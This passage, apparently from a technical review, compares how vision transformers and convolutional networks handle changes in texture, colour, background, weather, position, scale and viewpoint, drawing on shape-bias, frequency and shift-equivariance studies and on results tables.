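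A much larger experiment, *DINOv3*, had a different outcome. It trains ViT and ConvNeXt students from a single teacher, a plain ViT with about 300 times as many parameters as DeiT-S. Few recent comparisons train both families from the same teacher. The next table uses 512×512-pixel images and omits the two smallest ConvNeXts, whose listed scores on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are identical, probably by mistake.

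| Student | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | ImageNet, corrected labels (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 216 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 81 | 89.2 | 78.2 | 61.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 152 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 65.2 |
| ViT-L | 300 | 721 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |

ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B have almost the same number of parameters and the same ImageNet accuracy. ConvNeXt-B is 1.5 points better on renditions, and ViT-B is 2.8 points better on ObjectNet's household photographs. ViT-B needs far more computation than ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt-L needs less computation than ViT-B and is more accurate on both sets, but has more than twice as many parameters. Which architecture does better on ObjectNet therefore depends on whether one compares models with similar parameter counts or similar computation.

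Changing the training of the same ConvNeXt-B has a larger effect on renditions. With 256×256-pixel images, which suit the older network better, the version trained on ImageNet-22k labels scores 57.3% on ImageNet-R and the distilled version scores 77.2%. On ObjectNet the gain is only 2.6 points, from 53.6% to 56.2%. *DINOv3* reports only overall ObjectNet scores, so it doesn't show which attributes account for ViT-B's 2.8-point lead.

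## Explanations for sensitivity to texture, colour and background

The most common explanation for mistakes on unusual materials is based on filter size. A 3×3 filter covers a tiny part of an object, such as a bit of fur or bark, so a convolutional network can easily learn to classify by local texture. Attention can combine information from an ear, a muzzle and a tail within one layer, which should make it easier for a transformer to learn an object's overall shape. A new material changes an object's texture but not its shape, so it should cause more mistakes in convolutional networks than in transformers.

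There is good evidence that local texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested BagNets, which are ResNet-50s modified so that each unit receives information from only a small square of the image. A BagNet limited to squares of 9×9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When both were trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, where software has replaced the original textures, the BagNet scored 10.0% and the ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. A network of any architecture therefore has little need to learn overall shapes to do well on ImageNet.

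### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 broad categories, and used only pictures that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. Style-transfer software then combined the two sets into 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They calculated shape bias as follows:

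S = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of images that a network assigns to the shape's class, and N_texture is the number that it assigns to the texture's class. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks are convolutional but their scores differ, so convolution alone doesn't determine shape bias.

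The shape bias formula ignores every image that a network assigns to neither its shape class nor its texture class. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) also notes this limitation. Suppose one network classifies 40 of 100 images by shape and 10 by texture, and another classifies 60 by shape and 30 by texture. The first network has a higher shape bias (80% against 67%) even though it recognises fewer shapes.

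*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) instead uses the share of all images classified by shape. ViTs with 32×32-pixel patches did better than ViTs with 16×16-pixel patches on this measure, but not in ordinary accuracy. Every patch can attend to every other in both versions, so the reach of attention doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a coarser grid helped convolutional networks on Stylized-ImageNet. Some of the apparent effect of attention may therefore come from the plain ViT's large patches.

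### Shape bias in ConvNeXt and ViT

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found a higher shape bias in DeiT-S than in the similarly sized ResNet-50. But only DeiT-S was trained with heavy augmentation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of training. Vishniakov and colleagues later repeated the test with ConvNeXt and ViT.

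| Shape bias (%) | ConvNeXt, supervised | ViT, supervised | ConvNeXt, CLIP | ViT, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28.1 | – | – | – |
| Small | 31.6 | 35.0 | – | – |
| Base | 33.3 | 39.8 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| Large | 39.8 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 53.9 |
| Huge | 41.3 | 57.1 | 67.0 | 58.5 |

With supervised training, ViT has a higher shape bias than ConvNeXt at every size, and also when the networks are paired by computation. The small ViT scores 6.9 points higher than ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the large ViT scores 10.0 points higher than the huge ConvNeXt. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt tends towards texture-related features because convolution is local.

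With CLIP training, though, the two base networks have almost the same shape bias, and the huge ConvNeXt's is 8.5 points higher than the huge ViT's, with little more than half as many parameters. This ConvNeXt has a higher shape bias than any ViT in the table, which suggests that local filters don't prevent a network from learning shape. More training data probably helped, because the two larger CLIP pairs were trained on five times as much as the base pair.

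Vishniakov and colleagues also cite a 22-billion-parameter ViT, trained by Dehghani and colleagues in 2023, that reached a shape bias of 87%. That is 30 percentage points above their own huge supervised ViT and 9 below humans. Scale seems to affect shape bias a great deal, although larger networks usually also get more training data.

### A higher shape bias doesn't make a network robust

Researchers can also raise shape bias without changing the architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Networks whose training included stylised images were more robust to almost every distortion tested except blur.

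The benefit didn't carry over to ImageNet-E, where the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images had a larger average drop than the ordinary one (16.98 points against 15.72). Li and colleagues suspect that the model trained on stylised images relies too much on shape. In one photograph, it attended to a sea urchin but classified the animal as an acorn, which has a similar outline, although the texture was clearly a sea urchin's.

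The ImageNet-E result is weaker evidence against shape bias than it appears, because the network tested probably isn't the one with a shape bias of 81%. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 60.2% when it was trained on stylised images alone, but only to 74.6% when it was trained on stylised and ordinary images together. The network tested on ImageNet-E scored 1.1 points below the ordinary ResNet-50 on unedited photographs, which fits the mixed training much better. Its shape bias may therefore be well below 81%.

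Most of the extra loss came from adversarial backgrounds, small objects and moved or rotated objects. On the three background edits that don't involve an adversarial classifier, the network trained on stylised images lost 11.1 points on average and the ordinary one lost 11.3. ImageNet-E leaves the object's own texture intact, so it can't measure the benefit that stylised training is most likely to bring. Still, the result shows that reducing a network's reliance on texture doesn't make it more robust to attribute changes in general.

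Naseer and colleagues found a similar result with a transformer. Stylised training gave DeiT-S a shape bias of 93%, close to the human level, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 52.5%. Its error on corrupted photographs, including those with rain, fog and snow, was 84.0, compared with 54.6 for the ordinary DeiT-S. Much of this difference may come from augmentation, which they switched off for stylised training because it made training unstable.

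In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, to rule out effects of architecture. Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. None of the biases they measured, including shape bias, predicted performance across all their tests. The tests used general collections such as ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R rather than changes to single attributes. Still, the results make it risky to infer robustness from a high shape bias, especially when the networks also differ in architecture.

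### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict test exaggerates texture bias. The "texture" in the test's images also contains colours and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the image. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

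A preference between two conflicting cues also doesn't show how much a network needs either of them. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured retained performance. They used 800 images from 16 categories and made four changes:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the shape of an eye or a wheel, they did the same with a 6×6 grid.
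- To suppress texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, with each image on screen for a fifth of a second. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each network kept.

| | Parameters (millions) | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
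| People | – | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 26 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 26 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 29 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 29 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 87 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 87 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 88 | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 87 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

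The ResNet-50 with the basic recipe keeps four-fifths of its accuracy when smoothing removes most of the texture, but little more than a quarter after the 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape. The modern recipe more than doubles its score on the 6×6 shuffle and makes it less sensitive to smoothing. The two ConvNeXts have a third of the parameters of the supervised transformers but keep about as much accuracy after smoothing, so attention does not visibly reduce sensitivity to the loss of texture.

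The results for shuffled images fit poorly with the idea that attention favours overall shape. A network that depended on the arrangement of an object's parts should do badly when those parts are scrambled. Yet after the 3×3 shuffle, the transformers keep about as much accuracy as the modern convolutional networks, and after the 6×6 shuffle, DeiT and Swin keep more. Naseer and colleagues also found that DeiTs tolerated shuffled patches better than convolutional networks did. Augmentation may be part of the reason, since Burgert and colleagues warn that some augmentations resemble their alterations to the images.

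Their title is stronger than their evidence supports, though. By their own measure, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place. The 16 categories are also broad and easy, and a ResNet-50 classified most of the images with high confidence. When they used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of which are similar breeds or species, a ResNet-50 kept an average of only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing. It kept 24% after the 6×6 shuffle, so local shape mattered more than texture, but texture was still important.

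Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of image. The networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture, and those trained on medical images generally depended more on colour. The architecture was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the data and the task.

### Smoothing and sharpening

A second explanation is that the two architectures treat spatial frequencies differently. Low frequencies carry broad differences across an image, such as between a dark dog and a bright lawn, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur. Park and Kim argue in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) that attention weakens high frequencies and convolution strengthens them.

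Attention smooths because it replaces each patch's vector with a weighted average, in which no weight is negative. For example, if a row of numbers alternates between 1 and −1, the finest possible pattern, averaging each number with its right-hand neighbour gives 0 everywhere. The same averaging leaves a row of 1s unchanged. Convolutional weights can be negative, so a filter can sharpen. The filter (−1, 3, −1) makes the alternating pattern five times as strong and also leaves a row of 1s unchanged.

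Park and Kim measured the frequencies inside trained networks and found that ViT tended to reduce the high ones while ResNet amplified them. They then added noise of one frequency band at a time to the input images:

x′ = x + F⁻¹(F(δ) ⊙ M)

Here δ is random noise, F is the Fourier transform, and the mask M keeps only the chosen band. High-frequency noise harmed ResNet more than ViT, and low-frequency noise harmed ViT more. Park and Kim associate high frequencies with texture and low frequencies with shape, so they see the result as support for the idea that convolution favours texture and attention favours shape. They trained their networks with the same DeiT-style recipe, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but they mainly used a ResNet-50 and a tiny ViT.

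The contrast between attention and convolution is less clear in whole networks. In the ViT's early layers, attention strengthened high frequencies, as convolution does. The small fully connected networks that follow attention in each block also strengthened them. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) presents a mathematical argument that the parts of a transformer other than attention, including its shortcut connections, can only slow the loss of fine detail, because they amplify all frequencies equally. This is hard to reconcile with Park and Kim's measurements, unless the theory describes the trend over many layers rather than the effect of each layer.

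A transformer could smooth its features heavily and still classify photographs by fine texture. A plain ViT turns each 16×16-pixel patch into a vector before applying attention. Averaging across patches smooths the differences between these vectors, but a vector can still carry information about fine texture, such as fur, inside its patch.

The frequency explanation also differs from the first one on which part of attention matters. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, Park and Kim found that a ViT was more accurate when each patch could attend only within a 5×5 neighbourhood than when attention was global. They conclude that attention helps because its weights depend on the image, and that its long range is a hindrance. If they are right, the transformers' advantage doesn't come from combining distant parts of an object.

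Relying on fine detail isn't always a weakness. Gavrikov and Keuper filtered the low frequencies out of images, leaving only fine detail, and measured how much accuracy each of their ResNet-50s kept. To their surprise, the networks that did well on these images tended to generalise better.

More recent work has looked at phase. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Phase therefore carries much of the information about where edges and objects are. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformers' weaknesses, describes experiments by Kim and colleagues in which attacks that altered phase did more damage to ViT, DeiT and Swin than to ResNet, even when people could hardly see the change. Mondal and Jagtap attribute this to attention's emphasis on global structure.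 Because an attack searches for the most harmful alteration, the result is weak evidence about how these models handle ordinary changes in material or weather.

### Material and colour

Both explanations predict that transformers will handle new materials better than convolutional networks. The segmentation networks on Pascal-EA fit this prediction, but most of the convolutional ones had a ResNet-50 backbone. The advantage is much less clear in comparisons with ConvNeXt. Vishniakov and colleagues' supervised ViT-B has a shape bias 6.5 points higher than ConvNeXt-B's, but the two had similar error ratios on ImageNet-X's photographs of unusual textures. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B also performed about equally well when Pinto and colleagues gave objects the texture of another class. ViT-L did much better than ConvNeXt-L on that test, which fits the larger gap in shape bias between those two networks.

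*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a more direct test. It alters images from CIFAR-10, another collection of tiny photographs, until the original texture is gone but some of the edges remain. At all the stronger settings, the ViT's retained performance was 0.08 to 0.11 lower than the convolutional network's, although a ViT should be better at using the remaining edges. However, the test probably favoured the convolutional network, because the alterations were designed so that another convolutional network, a ResNet-18, would still classify the images correctly.

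Colour is a separate cue from shape and texture, so the first explanation predicts little difference between the families, which is what the tests found. In the greyscale test, ConvNeXt kept slightly more of its accuracy than Swin and slightly less than ViT. The segmentation networks also barely differed after colour edits.

### Weather

Fog hides surface texture but leaves the outlines of nearby objects visible, so a network with a higher shape bias should have an advantage. Under the frequency explanation, snow and rain should hurt convolutional networks more because they add fine specks and streaks, while fog should hurt transformers more because its effect is smooth and mostly low-frequency.

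The evidence is too inconsistent to show whether transformers handle unusual weather better than convolutional networks. In *NOVUM*'s results on photographs of unusual weather, ViT-B and Swin-T were 7.4 and 12.5 points more accurate than ConvNeXt. But Zhao and colleagues found no clear difference between the accuracy Swin-T and ResNet-50 lost on unusual photographs, and ConvNeXt-T made fewer errors than Swin-T on ImageNet-C, which covers blur and digital noise as well as weather. A useful test would compare a matched pair of networks on fog and snow separately.

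### Backgrounds

*ObjectCompose* found that strongly textured backgrounds hurt modern convolutional networks less than transformers, with ConvNeXt-B losing 3 points less than DeiT-B. If convolutional networks relied on texture, these backgrounds should have misled them more.

The frequency explanation fails in a similar way on ImageNet-E's "more complex" backgrounds. Their extra detail should especially harm a network that amplifies high frequencies, but ConvNeXt-B lost less accuracy on them than Swin-B or ViT-B. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost much more, at 13.4 points, but the same architecture with an improved training recipe lost only 7.4, less than ViT-S (9.0).

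Transformers did better than ResNets in one background test, in which Moayeri and colleagues replaced the surroundings in RIVAL10 images with plain grey. A grey background contains no texture and almost no fine detail, so neither explanation obviously accounts for that advantage.

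## Explanations for sensitivity to size, position, viewpoint and occlusion

Convolution has a built-in advantage for only one kind of geometric change, a shift in position. Most convolutional networks weaken this advantage by downsampling their feature maps between layers, which breaks exact shift equivariance.

### How downsampling and patches break equivariance

The table shows what happens when the only bright pixel in a row of six moves one place to the right. The layer applies the filter (−1, 2, −1), which responds to a pixel that is brighter than its neighbours, and then replaces negative numbers with zero.

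| Step | Original | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Filter, then negatives set to zero | 0 0 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 2 0 0 |
| Keep every second number | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Blur first, then keep every second number | 0 1 0 | 0 0.5 0.5 |

When the pixel moves one place, the filter's response moves with it, so the filter is equivariant. Downsampling then keeps the response for the original image but discards it for the shifted one. Averaging the whole grid at the end doesn't remove this difference, since it gives 2/3 for the original and 0 for the shifted version.

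The cause is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the smaller grid appears as a false coarse pattern. For example, the row 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1, 1 when a layer keeps every second number, or −1, −1 if the pattern starts one pixel later. Blurring with the weights (¼, ½, ¼) before downsampling removes most of the fine detail. In the last row of the table, the numbers still differ after a shift, but their average is the same.

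Deep networks downsample several times, and exact invariance holds only for shifts that are a multiple of the total downsampling factor. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give the example of InceptionResNetV2, a convolutional network with a total factor of 60. Exact invariance should hold for only 1 in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts of its input.

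A plain ViT has the same problem in its first step. Cutting an image into 16×16 patches and turning each into a vector is equivalent to applying 16×16 filters at every sixteenth pixel. With patches four pixels wide, a one-pixel shift might turn 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 into 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0. The bright pixel moves from the last position in one patch to the first position in the next, where a different weight applies. If the image shifts by exactly one patch, the patches have the same contents as before, but each receives the position embedding of its new location.

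Attention adds a further difficulty. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that ordinary softmax attention isn't equivariant to shifts of a fraction of a patch. They replace it with a version that compares channels instead of patches. The score for two channels is the sum of their products over all positions:

s(i, j) = Σ K_i(n) · Q_j(n), summed over all positions n

A shift moves both channels together, so the sum stays the same as long as whatever leaves one side of the image returns on the other. The network also blurs before downsampling and has no position embeddings. Neither kind of network is therefore exactly equivariant in its usual form, but researchers can redesign either kind to be much more equivariant.

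### Small shifts change the answers of both families

Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel change altered the top prediction of six convolutional networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The figure was close to 30% in some tests where they shrank a photograph and placed it on a black background, making it unlike most training images. When they moved an ordinary crop by one pixel, the prediction changed for between 5 and 14% of images in the results they list for VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

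The two ResNet-50s in that comparison came from different software packages, and their predictions changed for 6% and 14% of the ordinary crops. Differences in training or implementation can therefore more than double how often the same architecture changes its predictions. Azulay and Weiss also argue that random crops during training teach a network to tolerate shifts only in images that resemble its training images. This would explain why predictions changed so much more often with the black backgrounds.

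Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared many more networks. Their measure is the rate at which the output changes as the image begins to move. For a classifier f and an image x:

Lf(x) = d/dt f(T_t x), at t = 0

Gruver and colleagues measure how a network's outputs change as the image shifts by a distance t, which can be a fraction of a pixel. They take the derivative of the outputs with respect to t, which is zero for a perfectly invariant classifier. To get a single error value for a network, they square the length of this derivative vector, divide by the number of outputs and average over images. If the output is a grid, they shift it back by t before taking the derivative, so that output that moves with the image doesn't count as error. They then use the chain rule to split the network's total error into a contribution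 from each layer.

In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from the nonlinear functions after each filter. Setting negative values to zero creates sharp corners, which contain finer detail than the grid can represent. In ViTs, cutting the image into patches contributed the largest share of the error. The rest came from attention, normalisation and the small fully connected networks in each block.

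Gruver and colleagues found that, across 410 trained networks, more accurate ones tended to be less sensitive to small shifts. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks and ViTs did not differ significantly. Two other measures, which use shifts of up to ten pixels, showed similar trends. The training recipe also had a large effect. Wightman and colleagues' improved recipe reduced the sensitivity of ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, at least as much as adding a blur before downsampling did for ResNet-50.

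The 410 networks differ in size, training data and training recipe. These differences could easily hide a small advantage for convolution, so the result doesn't show that architecture has no effect. But a large and reliable advantage for small shifts should have been visible across so many networks.

Newer models can still change their answers when an image shifts by one pixel. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved a crop within a larger photograph, so that one column of pixels left the frame and another entered, as happens when a camera turns slightly. The table gives results for one-pixel shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the last two columns, a network passes only if its output stays the same for every one-pixel shift tested.

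| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Same label, random shift (%) | Same label, every shift (%) | Same nearest image, every shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 96.1 | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 62.4 |

ConvNeXt-L and the plain ViT DINOv2 have similar accuracy and are almost equally stable. With 1,000 photographs, the 0.9-point difference between them in the fourth column could easily be due to chance. Their similar stability fits the result of Gruver and colleagues, although the two networks were trained very differently.

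Shifman and Weiss emphasise the last column, in which a one-pixel shift affects about 40% of images even for the best models. For this test, they searched 1,300 photographs of the same class for the one with the most similar features. This test is very strict because several photographs of golf balls may be almost equally similar, so a tiny change in the features can change which one ranks first. The labels are much more stable.

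One remedy needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the photograph, and the network classifies only the crop with the highest score. If the photograph shifts by one pixel, the same crop usually still scores highest. With one such rule, the share of images that kept the same predicted label under every one-pixel shift rose to 98.8% for DINOv2 and 98.5% for ConvNeXt-L. Accuracy fell by 1.7 and 4.5 points, respectively.

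The redesigned transformer of Michaeli and Soudry is also much more stable. After a random half-pixel shift, it gave 99.4% of images the same label as before, compared with 89.8% for the network it was based on. Its accuracy was only 0.2 points lower, but training took 487 hours instead of 69. They also compared several existing transformers on shifts of up to six pixels that moved part of the scene out of view. The plain ViT lost the most accuracy, despite having about three times as many parameters as Swin-T, but it did better than Swin when the image moved by fractions of a pixel. They didn't test a convolutional network, so the results don't show which of the two families is more stable.

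### Larger shifts slightly favour convolution

Aliasing mainly explains erratic changes after tiny shifts. Position embeddings may matter more when an object moves a long way across the frame, because a plain ViT has to learn that a dog in one corner and a dog in another are the same kind of thing. A convolutional network uses the same filters in both corners.

Vishniakov and colleagues tested larger shifts on their matched ConvNeXts and ViTs by moving the crop along the longer side of each photograph. A shift of 5 pixels changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Individual answers probably still changed, with about as many becoming right as wrong. With a shift of 100 pixels, supervised ConvNeXt-B lost 2.3 points and ViT-B lost 2.9. ConvNeXt lost less in all seven pairs, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. This difference is in the direction the explanation predicts, but it is small, and such a large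 shift can also push part of the object out of the picture.

Other results on position are loosely consistent with this explanation. Moving a small object on ImageNet-E lowered accuracy more for plain ViT-B than for ConvNeXt-B, and in rendered scenes ViT-B was more sensitive to position than ResNet-50 until both were fine-tuned.

### Small objects and the size of the grid

The size of the grid cells, another part of the design, could explain sensitivity to size. In ConvNeXt and Swin, the cells grow in stages from 4×4 to 32×32 pixels, while in a plain ViT they stay at 16×16 pixels.

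An object that fills 5% of a 224×224 image covers about 2,500 pixels. That is the area of about 10 patches in a plain ViT, but about 157 cells in the first stage of ConvNeXt or Swin. The early layers of ConvNeXt and Swin can therefore relate an animal's eye to its ear before merging them into one cell. Large objects need less of this detail, and the later stages can relate their parts over longer distances. Networks with stages therefore have features at several scales, while a plain ViT has to extract all the detail inside a patch in one step.

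The explanation has limits. A classifier usually reads only the last grid, where the same object covers just two or three cells in ConvNeXt or Swin, fewer than in a plain ViT. The finer grids help only if the early layers pass on the features they detect. Stages also don't make a network equivariant to size, because each stage has its own filters. A filter that detects a large ear isn't automatically available for a small one.

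Vishniakov and colleagues tested two changes of scale that help assess the idea. They enlarged each photograph and kept only its centre, and separately gave the networks whole photographs at other resolutions. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in each condition.

| Network | Usual 224×224 image (%) | Enlarged three times (%) | Whole image, 112×112 (%) | Whole image, 640×640 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
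| ConvNeXt-T, supervised | 82.9 | 63.2 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 82.7 | 48.2 | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised | 85.5 | 68.5 | 78.1 | 81.5 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 85.5 | 54.8 | 69.5 | 74.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 66.3 | 33.3 | 51.5 | 18.9 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 67.0 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 51.9 |

The enlarged images provide little evidence about small objects. Tripling the size leaves only a ninth of the original area in view, so the test both enlarges the object and removes parts of it. Supervised ConvNeXt-B lost 17 points and ViT-B lost 31. But on ImageNet-E, where the enlarged object stayed whole, ViT-B lost slightly less than ConvNeXt-B. The missing parts, or the way each training recipe crops images, may therefore explain much of ConvNeXt's lead. With CLIP training, the base ViT lost slightly less than the base ConvNeXt, although ConvNeXt was well ahead at the two larger model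 sizes.

The 112×112 images are more relevant, because every object has only a quarter of its usual pixels. A plain ViT then has 49 patches instead of 196. Supervised ConvNeXt-B lost 7.4 points and ViT-B lost 16.0, and with CLIP training the losses were 14.8 and 27.9. ConvNeXt lost less in all seven pairs, which fits the idea that large patches make small objects harder to recognise. But the difference was only 1.5 points between ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, which need about the same computation. Vishniakov and colleagues also had to interpolate the ViTs' position embeddings for the new grid, which may have lowered their accuracy.

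Some ConvNeXts failed badly at 640×640 pixels. ConvNeXt-T fell to 21.1%, while ViT-S scored 70.9%. The next larger supervised ConvNeXt scored 80.6%, so the failure can't be a general property of the architecture, but it shows that a network with several stages can still fail when scale changes.

### Why Swin can trail ConvNeXt on small objects

Grid size can't explain differences between ConvNeXt and Swin, because their grids have the same sizes at every stage. Yet ConvNeXt lost less on small objects in all three size pairs on ImageNet-E's photographs, and in three of the five pairs in the simulated kitchen.

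Swin's windows are one possible cause, but probably not the main one. In the first stage, a window covers 28×28 pixels, so the borders between windows will often cut through an object about 50 pixels wide and separate its parts until the next layer. ConvNeXt has no such borders because it centres its filter on every cell. If borders were the main problem, Swin should also lose more accuracy than ConvNeXt when a small object moves, since the move changes where the borders cut it. On ImageNet-E, the move itself lowered the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B by almost the same amount.

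The background is a more plausible cause, at least for photographs. When an object shrinks to 5% of the image, the other 95% is background, and ConvNeXt also lost less than Swin when only the background changed. Its lead on small objects could therefore come partly from coping better with backgrounds. The kitchen results are harder to explain this way, because the surroundings were the same for both networks and ConvNeXt had no lead in two pairs.

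Chance differences between trained networks may explain that inconsistency, since the original Swin-S seems unusually weak. A direct test would keep Swin's layout and training recipe, replace only the attention with convolution, and train several copies of each version.

### Three-dimensional rotation has to be learned

When an object moves across a photograph, its pixels change position but nearly all keep their values. Turning a microwave around, however, hides the door and brings the back into view. Two microwaves may look identical from the front but different from behind, so no fixed operation on the front view could produce the correct back view for both.

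Neither convolution nor attention can therefore build in equivariance to this kind of rotation the way convolution does for shifts. A network has to learn from its training images that the door and the back belong to the same class, so variety in those images is the most obvious influence. This explanation fits the large and similar losses that Ibrahim and colleagues found in both families when the pose changed.

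Rotating a flat image is a simpler problem because all the information remains in view. Designers can build rotation equivariance into a network, but a plain ViT can also learn it. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a masked autoencoder on handwritten digits at every angle and got an error rate of 1.14%, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for networks designed for rotation. The images were simple and the training set included rotated examples, so the result doesn't show that a ViT would learn to recognise the unseen side of an object.

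The usual kinds of augmentation don't provide such views either. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with PixMix, which mixes photographs with abstract patterns. Accuracy rose from 71.5 to 75.6% in unusual weather but stayed at about 76% for unusual poses. AugMix and stylised images didn't help much with pose. These methods change how the visible side of an object looks without showing its other sides.

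Architecture could still affect how well a network learns from the views in its training data. ConvNeXt usually did better than Swin when the viewpoint changed in the simulated kitchen, and both networks in each pair had the same training data. Neither equivariance to shifts nor the size of the grid obviously explains that advantage.

### NeMo stores the object in three dimensions

A network can handle viewpoint differently if its designers give it a three-dimensional model. Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), in *NeMo*, did this for pose estimation, where the category is already known and the task is to find which way the object faces. NeMo has a 3D mesh for a category such as cars, and it stores a learned feature vector at each point of the mesh. It estimates the pose as follows:

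1. A ResNet-50 with extra upsampling layers turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors.
2. The software rotates the mesh to a trial pose and projects its stored vectors onto the same grid.
3. It compares the two grids and adjusts the pose to reduce the difference.

Leaving out constants and the treatment of occlusion, it looks for the pose m that minimises:

E(m) = Σ ‖f_i − θ_i(m)‖² + Σ ‖f_k − β‖²

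The first sum covers the grid cells i that the mesh projects onto, and the second covers the remaining cells k. Here f is the photograph's feature vector in a cell, θ_i(m) is the mesh's feature vector projected there, and β is a typical background vector. If part of the object is hidden, NeMo can treat the cells there as background so that they don't distort the pose estimate.

NeMo's mesh represents how a car's parts are arranged, so the model can predict where they should appear from an angle missing from its training images. In one test, Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille trained NeMo and ordinary networks on front and rear views only, then tested them on side views. NeMo generalised much better.

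Zhao and colleagues later tested NeMo on real photographs with one unusual attribute. The table gives the share of estimates within 30° of the true pose.

| Photographs | Ordinary ResNet-50 (%) | NeMo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 62.4 | 66.7 |
| Unusual pose | 45.2 | 56.9 |
| Unusual shape | 43.5 | 51.7 |
| Unusual texture | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Unusual context | 50.8 | 51.3 |
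| Unusual weather | 49.5 | 49.8 |

NeMo leads by 11.7 points on unusual poses and 8.2 on unusual shapes, but by at most 1.2 on the three appearance attributes. The margins of error are 1.5 to 3 points, so the difference between geometry and appearance is unlikely to be due to chance. Both methods use a ResNet-50 to extract features, so convolution doesn't prevent a system from handling new poses better.

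The gain probably comes not only from the 3D model but also from NeMo's training, which makes features differ from one part of an object to another. When Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille used features from an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 instead, accuracy on unoccluded objects fell from 86.7% to 69.7%. A detailed mesh wasn't necessary, because versions that replaced it with simple boxes did at least as well in most tests.

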